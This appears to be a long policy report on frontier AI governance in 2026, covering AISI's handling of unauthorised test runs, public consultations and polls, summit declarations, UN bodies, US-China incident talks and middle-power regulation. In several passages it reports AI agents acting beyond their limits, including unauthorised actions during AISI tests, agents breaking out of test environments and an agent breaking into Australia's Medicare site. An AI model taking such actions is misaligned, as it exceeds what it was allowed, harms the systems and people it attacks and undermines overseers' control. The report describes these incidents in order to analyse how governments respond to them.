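The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed them on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has since decided to restrict internet access more tightly and to monitor its tests as they happen. It also plans an outside review by METR, a US evaluation group. Most proposals for compulsory testing focus on what developers must show testers. After July, they should also cover how testers must contain the models and whom testers must tell when something goes wrong.

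### Needing someone else's permission

Ten days after Canada and Japan announced their access to Mythos Preview, the US government issued the order that led Anthropic to shut down two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so Canada and Japan presumably kept their access to Mythos Preview. British customers lost Fable 5 even though AISI had helped to test its safeguards before release.

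Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that nobody was at fault but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this". Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to "build out and diversify". Canada was already trying to do this, and the American order strengthened the case for it. According to Crawford and colleagues, Canada had signed a technology alliance with Germany in February, and in April Cohere had agreed to buy the German developer Aleph Alpha.

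Elsewhere, the fear of losing access led to different conclusions. It supported the Indian proposals for a $5 billion AI fund and Ha Jung-woo's argument that Korea needs its own frontier model. In Britain, it gave Jonathan Reynolds a reason to oppose an AI law.

Mythos did little to change what governments require of developers. Australia announced its six duties after an agent broke into the Medicare website, and Britain proposed its amendment after the Hugging Face hack. Ministers seem to have responded more to actual intrusions than to a model that could carry them out.

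Hugging Face ran into the access problem while investigating that hack. The Straits Times reports that the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for analysing the intrusion, so the company used Zhipu's GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that no government could cut off.

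## How are people consulted about AI risk, and what do they say?

Many governments have asked the public about AI, but few have asked whether it could cause a catastrophe. They have mostly used four methods. Anyone can answer an open written consultation. An expert task force is temporary and advises a minister by a deadline, while an advisory council usually sits for longer and can help draft policy. A citizen assembly brings together ordinary people, chosen partly by lot, to discuss a question before giving their views.

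| Method | Case | Who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written consultation | Australia, June to August 2023 | Over 500 submissions | Whether existing rules were adequate for AI |
| Written consultation | Australia, from September 2024 | Over 300 submissions | The ten proposed guardrails |
| Written consultation | India, from January 2025 | Over 2,500 comments | Draft governance guidelines |
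| Written consultation | Canada, October 2025 | Over 11,300 respondents | A new national strategy |
| Task force | Canada, reports published February 2026 | 28 members | The same strategy |
| Advisory council | Japan, August 2024 to February 2025 | A government council and its study group | Whether Japan needed an AI law |
| Citizen assembly | Taiwan, March 2024 | 447 people | AI and the reliability of online information |

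### Canada's 26 questions

Canada's industry ministry, ISED, gave the public 31 days to answer 26 questions, which are listed in its *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). Seven were about commercialising AI or helping Canadian companies grow, including one on what would make those companies "own the podium". Three were about safe systems and public trust, and three were about security. None mentioned catastrophe or loss of control. The closest question was about "emerging security risks", so people who feared a catastrophe had to raise it themselves.

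The respondents were not representative of Canada's population. Of the 1,860 who named their sector, 35% worked in technology and 15% in arts and entertainment. About 3,100 gave a location, and only 7.6% were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's people. Four respondents said they were under 18. Most respondents left these questions blank, so the figures are only a rough guide.

ISED used four language models to sort the 64,600 answers by theme, and human reviewers checked that at least 90% went into the right category. That is good enough for a common theme such as training, but may be too inaccurate for a rare one. If 1% of the answers (about 650) had been about loss of control, up to about 6,500 answers could still have been in the wrong category.

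The ministry's summary didn't show how many people held each view, so BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* counted keywords in the entries. It found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of them and about ethical or environmental harms in 34.6%, but had no category for catastrophe. Readers also can't tell from a keyword count whether someone who wrote "privacy" wanted more of it or thought the existing rules were enough.

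### Who sat on the task force

Evan Solomon, the AI minister, divided the task force's members among eight themes. Four members, including the chief AI officer of the developer Cohere, covered safe systems and public trust. Critics thought the whole task force relied too much on the technology industry's view, according to Advisor.ca's *Delayed federal AI strategy coming soon, says minister*.

The legal scholar Scassa writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the task force had no Black member until academics protested and the government hurriedly appointed a law student. She also argues that a short deadline favours people with time and resources over small businesses, campaign groups and anyone with a full-time job.

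Some civil society groups boycotted the consultation. A group of 160 organisations set up a rival People's Consultation on AI, according to ICLMG (2026), a civil liberties coalition that took part. The rival consultation drew 65 submissions (Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*). The boycott drew attention to a real fault, but it left the official record with fewer submissions from the people most likely to ask for strict rules.

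The task force's members disagreed about regulation in their 32 reports. Some wanted to move quickly, and others feared that broad rules would slow adoption and burden Canadian firms while trying to govern technology that Canada does not control. Geist (2026) found in *An Illusion of Consensus* that the government's summary downplayed this disagreement. Geist, a law professor, had also used AI to summarise the reports, so his comparison could contain errors, but the ministry had published every report and anyone could check it against them.

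### Australia asked about frontier models

Australia's 2023 consultation lasted about two months. Individuals sent about a fifth of the submissions, and the rest came mostly from organisations such as companies, universities, law firms and campaign groups. The Australian Government reports that another 345 people attended online town halls and more than 200 joined roundtables.

Australia's discussion paper left security out of its scope and used surgical robots and self-driving cars as its examples of high risk. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) describes submissions that still warned of "highly capable and potentially dangerous frontier models" and asked for rules that would apply before any harm occurred. Respondents broadly agreed that voluntary promises were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. Industry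 preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones.

The 2024 consultation discussed catastrophic risk in much more detail. The Australian Government's *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* gave catastrophic harm "such as via weaponisation" as a reason to regulate in advance. It also discussed loss of control, but described its likelihood and severity as unclear. The government asked about covering only models above a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, instead of every general-purpose model.

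Officials could use the answers to these questions in a law, but few members of the public could say anything useful about a compute threshold. Consultations that ask precise questions about frontier AI will tend to draw responses from specialists and companies. More people respond to a broad consultation like Canada's, but officials learn less about frontier AI from it.

### Comments on drafts in India and Japan

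India published draft AI guidelines on 6 January 2025 and allowed 20 days for comments, then extended the deadline after civil society groups objected. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), an Indian digital rights group, complained that people could reply only through an online form and that the documents were in English, which most Indians do not speak. Lawyers, companies and English-speaking campaigners therefore had a large advantage. The draft's review of legal gaps covered deepfakes, cyber security, copyright and discrimination, so respondents had little prompting to comment on catastrophic risks.

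Japan consulted experts before the public. Its AI Strategy Council, chaired by the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, included academics, a lawyer and company executives. A study group under the council began work on possible legislation in August 2024 and heard from companies and specialists. The group's draft report had a section on threats to life, systemic risk and national security, so the public could comment on severe dangers.

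Japan's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires ministries to allow at least 30 days for comments on regulations. The rule does not apply to bills, but the government still invited comments on the council's draft from 26 December to 23 January. The final report came out twelve days later, on 4 February. That was enough time to correct errors and clarify wording, but hardly enough to reconsider whether companies should face fines.

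### Taiwan's assembly

Taiwan's digital ministry held workshops on AI in 2023 and a larger online assembly on 23 March 2024. For the assembly, it sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, then selected a group from the volunteers that resembled the population. The 447 participants discussed in small groups how AI and online platforms should deal with false information and fraud. A platform developed at Stanford University managed the discussions.

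Random invitations reach people who would never write to a ministry, but those who volunteer are still likely to be more interested in the subject and more comfortable online than the general public. The assembly also had a narrow subject, deception that many Taiwanese had already encountered, and did not consider whether anyone should build superintelligence.

Canada has held a similar consultation for young people. Gen(Z)AI (2026) brought them together with experts in Toronto, Montreal, Vancouver and Halifax between November 2025 and April 2026, and also ran an online discussion. Participants wanted AI that put privacy, safety, transparency and human well-being first. Almost any group would probably want the same, so the finding gives ministers little help with decisions that involve trade-offs.

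### Which publics are worried?

Surveys can avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose whom to ask. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US research institute, surveyed people in 25 countries, including more than 28,000 outside the United States. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was 49% in Australia, 48% in Brazil, 45% in Canada, 39% in Britain, 28% in Japan and 16% in South Korea.

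The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about their trust in AI between November 2024 and January 2025. In advanced economies, 39% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones. About three-quarters of Indians and nearly four-fifths of Nigerians were willing, compared with about a third of Australians and Canadians. KPMG, which helped pay for the study, sells advice on adopting AI.

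One possible reason for the gap is that people in poorer countries expect to gain more from AI. An AI tutor or medical assistant is more useful where teachers and doctors are scarce. Poorer countries also have younger populations, and Pew found that younger adults tend to be more excited about AI. Familiarity may matter too. Only 14% of adults in India and 12% in Kenya told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half in Japan.

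Part of the gap probably comes from how the surveys reached people. The Melbourne researchers recruited online, which in countries such as India and Nigeria reaches educated and urban people more easily than farmers. Pew interviewed people face to face in many poorer countries, which makes its samples there more representative.

Income alone doesn't explain how worried people are about AI. Brazil is about as worried as Australia, and South Korea is rich but among the least worried. Most South Koreans told Pew they were equally concerned and excited, so a question without that option might have made the country look much more anxious. Relying on one question could also mislead in Japan, where fewer than a third of people were mainly concerned about AI, but fewer than a third were willing to trust it.

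In 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked more than 23,000 people in 30 countries whether they agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous, and separately whether these made them excited. About half agreed with each statement. An activist and a technology company could each quote one of these results accurately and give opposite impressions.

### Support for rules, and for a ban

Support for regulation is high even where people like AI. In the Melbourne study, 70% of people across the 47 countries thought AI needed regulation, including about four-fifths in Britain and over three-quarters in Australia. The polling company Leger found in August 2025 that 85% of about 1,500 Canadians wanted governments to regulate AI. However, people's confidence in their own government varies. Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with a median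 of 55% across the 25 countries.

In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, asked about 3,500 people more specific questions. Of those surveyed, 72% said laws governing AI would make them more comfortable with it, and 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. Ministers still lack that power over frontier models.

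Campaigners have paid for some of the polls on stronger measures. In January 2025 ControlAI, which later organised the British parliamentarians' letter on superintelligence, commissioned YouGov to survey 2,344 British adults. Of those surveyed, 60% supported outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans", and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. YouGov is a reputable pollster and the sample was large, but ControlAI had an interest in which questions YouGov asked.

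The wording doesn't mention what people would give up under a ban. Someone might support a ban in general but change their mind if it meant waiting ten years for better cancer drugs. Others might become more supportive after hearing about AI agents that broke out of their test environments. In early 2024, University of Queensland researchers asked more than 1,000 Australians about the 2023 warning on extinction risk from AI, and about 80% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. This was easy to agree with because the question didn't specify which other priority should receive less money.

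When people name their own worries, extinction is seldom near the top. Canada's ministry, after reviewing polls and its consultation, lists privacy, lost jobs, false information and data centres' effect on the environment as particular concerns (ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026)). So there is good evidence that people support strict safety rules when a pollster offers them, but much weaker evidence that they mainly want the rules to prevent catastrophe. All the surveys with figures here predate the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed many people's views.

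### Did the answers change any decision?

Australia's 2023 consultation probably changed policy, but only for a time. In January 2024 the government concluded from the responses that existing law was likely to be inadequate, and promised to consider mandatory safeguards and specific duties for frontier models. The ten guardrails followed that September. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, reported overwhelming support for action on high-risk AI, although respondents disagreed about whether to pass a single AI act. A later minister still shelved the plan. The 800 submissions had less influence on whether Australia kept binding duties than the Medicare breach, which later helped bring them back.

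In Canada, Solomon had criticised too much attention to regulation before he consulted anyone. According to Geist's *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026), the June 2026 strategy contained no plans for AI-specific regulation. The government presented its approach as what "Canadians told us they wanted" (ISED, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with its own summary of the consultation, in which many respondents demanded strict regulation of generative AI and penalties for breaking the rules. Scassa noticed that in the summary's conclusion these demands had become a "general consensus" on certification, audits and education, which the government was probably planning anyway.

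The strategy did include a certification programme for trustworthy AI and $50 million to expand the safety institute. Respondents had asked for certification, so the consultation may have influenced that decision, but events probably mattered more. CFJC Today reports that experts thought the public debate had moved towards safety since Solomon's early focus on adoption, and Solomon said in the spring that he was still consulting because AI's impact had changed.

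Canada then held another consultation, on AI transparency, from 23 July to 23 September 2026 (Marks & Clerk's *The Government of Canada opens public consultation on AI transparency* (2026)). It dealt more directly with frontier risk. ISED asked how to track serious incidents and the activity of AI agents, and considered both mandatory reporting and a confidential system like aviation's, but has not committed to either.

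India's final guidelines differed substantially from the draft, but a new committee revised them (Press Information Bureau, 2025), and its own views may have influenced the changes as much as the comments did. After the final version appeared, the Internet Freedom Foundation, writing in The Wire, still called for binding duties on high-risk systems.

In Japan, a KPMG survey seems to have had more influence than the public comments. The council's report cited the survey, in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13% thought existing rules were enough to make it safe. The government used these figures to argue for a law, but the law it wrote does not include fines.

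Taiwan has the best claim to have turned public discussion into binding rules. In July 2024, less than four months after the assembly, its parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large online platforms to verify who pays for advertisements and can make them liable for victims' losses. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the assembly, credits participants with shaping these measures. Public anger about fake investment advertisements was already pushing the government in the same direction, so the assembly was not the only cause. But the participants discussed a specific problem while ministers were preparing a law on it, so ministers could use their answers.

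## What have these countries agreed with one another?

Since 2023 governments have issued declarations at four AI summits, linked their safety institutes and set up a scientific panel at the United Nations. None of these arrangements can make a frontier developer test a model or delay its release. Catastrophic risk was central to the first declaration, but by February 2026 the declarations no longer mentioned it. The agent attacks that summer led governments to take up the issue again. In September the United States and China agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents, and Britain now wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt common safeguards in 2027.

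### From Bletchley to Delhi

| Summit | Who signed | Words on the gravest risks | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No major AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks", including models that "evade human oversight" | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | None | United States, Britain |
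| Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | None | No major AI power |

At the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak got the United States and China to sign the same warning about the risks of frontier AI. The signatories promised to build a shared understanding of those risks and to keep meeting, but each country could still choose its own rules.

Ministers were more specific in Seoul. They named abilities that would make a model severely dangerous, such as helping terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons, and they planned to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. China took part in the meeting but didn't sign the ministers' statement.

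The Paris summit produced no thresholds. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and wanted it to cover investment, jobs and energy as well. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but the risks they promised to keep addressing were those "to information integrity", such as false news. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

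India made access to AI the priority at the Delhi summit. On security, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which even the Trump administration could accept. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

Evidence of misuse was growing throughout this period, so it would be wrong to conclude from the weaker summit texts that governments had studied the evidence and become less worried. Each summit's host set the agenda, and France and India had different priorities from Britain's. A text also tends to get weaker as more countries have to accept it, and Delhi had about three times as many signatories as Bletchley.

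None of the four declarations is binding. In September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), but their appeal isn't binding either. They wanted mandatory testing, shared incident reports and perhaps a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Canada, Australia, Finland and Norway were among them. The leaders could have started by requiring tests at home, but Canada has no law that does this and Australia has only announced one.

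### What companies promised at Seoul

The Seoul summit also produced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which 16 companies signed at the time and four more joined later. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life cycle, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. If it couldn't stay below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to publish all this in a frontier safety framework by the Paris summit.

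Eight of the twenty signatories come from outside the United States and the EU:

| Country | Company | Published a framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Cohere | Yes |
| South Korea | Naver | Yes |
| South Korea | Samsung Electronics | Apparently not |
| UAE | G42 | Yes |
| UAE | Technology Innovation Institute | Apparently not |
| China | Zhipu | No |
| China | MiniMax | No |
| China | 01.AI | No |

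Three of these eight signatories kept the promise to publish, compared with nine of the twelve American and European ones. Several important developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, never signed.

No government can enforce the commitments, and each company picks its own thresholds. They have still been more useful than the summit declarations, because outsiders can hold a company to the framework it publishes. The promise not to develop a model at all is the strongest that frontier companies have made jointly, but it is also the hardest to check, since only the company knows what its unreleased models can do.

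### The network of institutes

Governments agreed at Seoul to link their AI safety institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China and India were not members. In December 2025 Britain became the network's coordinator, and the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done.

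The network's main work is joint testing. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and learned that small differences in how they set up a test could change the score. This matters for any future agreement because if Korean and British evaluators get different results from the same model, neither government has much reason to rely on the other's tests, and a developer can quote whichever result it prefers. The later exercises, on ten languages and on AI agents, dealt with harder versions of the same problem.

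Joining the network gives an institute no new power to inspect a model. Experts at a private discussion in July thought the world also needed independent evaluators beyond the institutes and more data on how AI behaves in real use, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### The G7's code

The Hiroshima Process began in 2023, when Japan chaired the G7 group of rich democracies. It produced principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Developers can report on how they follow the code by answering a common list of questions, which makes companies easier to compare, but reporting is voluntary and poor answers carry no penalty.

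G7 leaders seem to be losing interest in the process. Officials updated the questions in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the texts the leaders adopted a month later at Évian, France, did not mention the process. The leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies and discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, and their declaration on digital safety was about children.

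### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in 2025. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel assesses the evidence. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its members. The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lets all 193 member states discuss what to do.

The panel presented its first report to the dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. The report found that the length of software tasks that agents can manage was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. Like Bengio's other reports, it recommended no policies, because the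 chairs thought that recommendations would politicize the evidence.

In more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. This helps to explain the Paris and Delhi declarations, because a government that mainly wants access to AI will quite easily give up strong language on catastrophe to get it.

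Neither the panel nor the dialogue can oblige a state or a company to do anything, and the dialogue might not last. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

The UN Security Council, which can bind states, held a high-level meeting on AI on 23 September. Bengio asked the meeting for a common way to define and report AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and Amodei repeated his proposal to start with a few narrow bans. But the United States and China can each veto any resolution, and Trump had just rejected global control of the technology.

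### Two rival groups

China has meanwhile been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials say it will help countries work together on innovation. A plan that China's planning agency released at the same conference covered eight areas of cooperation, including computing, open AI systems and security. An agreement between states can bind its members, but nothing in these aims would let the organisation inspect laboratories in China or elsewhere.

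The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. The group had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, and its founding declaration is not binding either. At its summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth.

Both groups offer their members technology, training or a place in the supply chain without asking them to restrain their developers in return. A country that depends on Beijing or Washington for its AI will also hesitate to criticise that government's companies.

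### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, could do more than anyone else to slow or check frontier AI. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP. On a visit to Washington in September, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's account in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026).

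The visit produced an agreement to hold regular talks and to open a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' wording. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China called them the "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks are about systems far beyond human ability.

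Bessent said that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. As of mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The governments also need to decide what counts as serious. GCSP's suggested list includes the theft of model weights, harmful cyber-attacks by an AI acting alone, and a significant loss of control. It suggests that incidents be reported within about 72 hours.

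A hotline between governments is useful only if one of them knows that something has happened. OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a Chinese laboratory has no clear duty to tell Beijing about an agent that escapes from an internal test. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they studied had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

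Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it does not cover commercial laboratories' AI agents.

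These are promises between two leaders, and either could drop them at any time. I would still not dismiss the channel, because a timely warning could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other.

### Britain's plans for the G20

Andy Burnham wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to act as an honest broker for a wider agreement (Stanciuc (2026), *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He told the UN in September that he wanted common principles and standards that would give governments the transparency and access they need, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). By the end of November, his proposal had become the "Manchester Compact", built on his four guardrails. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting,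 in Miami, and that Britain will open the institute's expertise to other countries.

The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement. Its members include the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Canada, Australia and Saudi Arabia, though not Singapore or the UAE. But it works by consensus, and its agreements have no legal force. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. After Shenzhen, the United States looks harder to persuade than China.

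The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants an international convention. A convention could oblige the states that ratified it to pass laws binding developers. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which Britain, Canada and Japan have signed, is a precedent, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and leaves national security to each state. A convention on frontier AI would also need a way to check what happens inside laboratories, which the institutes are only beginning to work out.

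Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come before further British legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This approach could become circular, because an international agreement would need national laws to take effect. If every government waits for the others before it legislates, none will have a law to apply the agreement with.

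The timetable is also slow. Burnham is aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepts that governments may have to start introducing safeguards sooner. In September 2026, Amodei forecast a rogue swarm within six to twelve months, a period that would end before the summit.

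## Can countries without frontier developers reduce the risk?

Andy Burnham's G20 plan would take until at least late 2027, but a country without a frontier developer could already take useful steps alone. It could require banks and hospitals to use AI more carefully, require reports of serious incidents, and set conditions for selling a model to its people. It has much less influence over what a laboratory in California or Hangzhou trains, and researchers disagree about whether it should try to gain some.

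### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions as they stood on 30 July 2026. The sample runs from Britain, Japan and South Korea to Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. It includes the EU and two of its members, but not the United States or China. The researchers found 101 documents on general-purpose AI with 382 relevant provisions, which they sorted into four areas:

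- assessing risks that could affect a whole sector or society;
- testing models and checking claims about them;
- banning certain uses or abilities, and watching for breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

Only 85 of the provisions (22%) are in binding law, and more than half of those are from the EU and Brazil. Brazil's AI bill has not passed, and its binding provisions come from narrower rules on courts, elections and crime.

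| Jurisdiction | All provisions | Binding provisions | Provisions on incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 44 | 12 | 2 |
| UAE | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| India | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | 1 |

Britain has nearly three times as many provisions as South Korea, but its twelve binding provisions all come from two laws, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Japan and Kenya have general AI documents that cover all four areas, but no binding law in any of them. South Africa has no provisions because it withdrew its draft policy. Chile and Nigeria each have one bill, which has not passed.

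Schwab and colleagues found that six of 136 provisions on testing are binding, and that two of those six apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's. Their summary differs slightly, because in it they write that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models or have them evaluated. Most testing provisions also let a company or agency check its own system, and few define a passing result.

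The study has several limits. Its framework comes partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU naturally fits it best. It leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules. It also relies on texts, with little observation of practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the UAE that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence. The figure of 22% therefore probably understates the pressure on domestic firms. It is a better guide to the pressure on foreign frontier developers, which have no such relationship with the ministry. The study also misses Australia's six duties and Britain's cyber amendment, which came after its July cut-off, though neither is in force yet.

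### An assessment of 24 countries

Qiao and colleagues graded 24 countries on 22 indicators for the World Internet Conference, using public information through August 2026. Their sample extends beyond countries without frontier developers to include the United States, China, France, Germany and Italy. The writing group, from Chinese institutions, warns against treating the results as a ranking.

The countries did best on institutions. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws, policies and ethical rules. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. About a fifth had them for controlling deployed systems, for instance by limiting an agent's permissions.

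This gap exists partly because some of the indicators are easy to meet. A national AI strategy and voting membership of the international standards committee both count towards the grade for institutions, though neither requires a government to test a model.

Thirteen countries appear in both studies. The two teams used different methods and worked in very different political settings, but both found that incident reporting was among the weakest areas. Their agreement is more convincing than either result alone, even though both relied mainly on published documents.

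### The case against trying

The best-known sceptic is Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. He argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that campaigners should stop trying to influence American and Chinese laboratories from other countries.

Leicht begins with the EU, which has delayed parts of its AI Act several times despite having one of the world's largest markets. He expects that if a rule became a real burden, a developer would enlist the US administration and use its own economic weight to get around it. A smaller country would presumably find this even harder to resist. Leicht thinks Europe's privacy law succeeded abroad partly because officials worked it out before many politicians were paying attention, whereas politicians are already paying attention to AI.

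Leicht also sees no way that a US government would let other countries decide what American laboratories may build, because AI is too important strategically and defying them would be an easy political win. He expects the same of later administrations, including Democratic ones.

Another premise is that companies may withhold their models from a country whose rules they dislike. Leicht only hints at this, but Jonathan Reynolds gave it as a reason for Britain not to legislate.

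Finally, Leicht thinks that trying to reduce the risk does harm. A government that uses its influence in Washington to push for global safety has less left for its own interests, and campaigners who ask for this are no longer listened to on other subjects. He would rather campaigners helped middle powers defend themselves against AI-aided crime and cope with lost jobs. He points out that the US can tax its AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs, but a country that buys its AI from those companies cannot. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly want middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

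Some of Leicht's argument has held up well. President Trump has explicitly rejected global control of AI, and British ministers have worried about offending Washington. But Leicht wrote in January 2026, before the heads of the leading laboratories asked for outside evaluators. A company that has publicly requested oversight will find it more awkward to ask the White House for protection from it. No country outside the EU has really tested his prediction, either. South Korea has put its fines on hold, and Australia has not introduced its bill.

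Schwab and colleagues reply that these countries have mostly made the change Leicht recommends. The great majority of their rules concern how people use AI, for example in public administration or finance. This leaves the countries exposed to models that nobody there uses. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare site was an internal OpenAI model with no Australian customer, so no duty on Australian users could have applied to it.

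### When companies have stayed away

Companies do sometimes withhold or withdraw AI products because of a country's rules:

- **Italy, 2023.** OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks after the data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. It returned with clearer notices and age checks.
- **Canada, 2023.** Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May, but Canadians waited until the following February while the company talked to regulators.
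- **Brazil, 2024.** Meta switched off its generative AI tools in July, after the data protection authority stopped it from training models on Brazilians' posts. The authority relented once Meta agreed to tell users and let them opt out, and Meta launched its AI assistant there in October.
- **EU, 2024.** Meta withheld its first Llama models that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation.
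- **South Korea, 2025.** DeepSeek took its app out of Korean app stores for about ten weeks to fix breaches of privacy law.

Governments have reason to fear losing a product, but in Italy, Brazil and South Korea, the company involved in each case changed its practices and returned within months. These cases are imperfect precedents, because they were mostly about personal data and none involved a compulsory safety test. A frontier model also matters more to the economy now than a chatbot did in 2023, so a country would lose more if the developer left, though the developer would lose more revenue too.

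The American order of June 2026, which was unrelated to any buyer's rules, led Anthropic to shut down two models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that businesses using the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, and that exemptions for trusted partners then allowed access to be restored selectively. The paper says the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. It warns that a country could lose access to the best models for its defence while attackers keep ones that are nearly as good.

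This weakens Reynolds's argument. A government that avoids regulation to protect its access can still lose that access, for reasons it does not control and may never learn. Staying friendly with Washington might help it keep access, but that doesn't rule out every duty on developers.

### What a condition of sale can achieve

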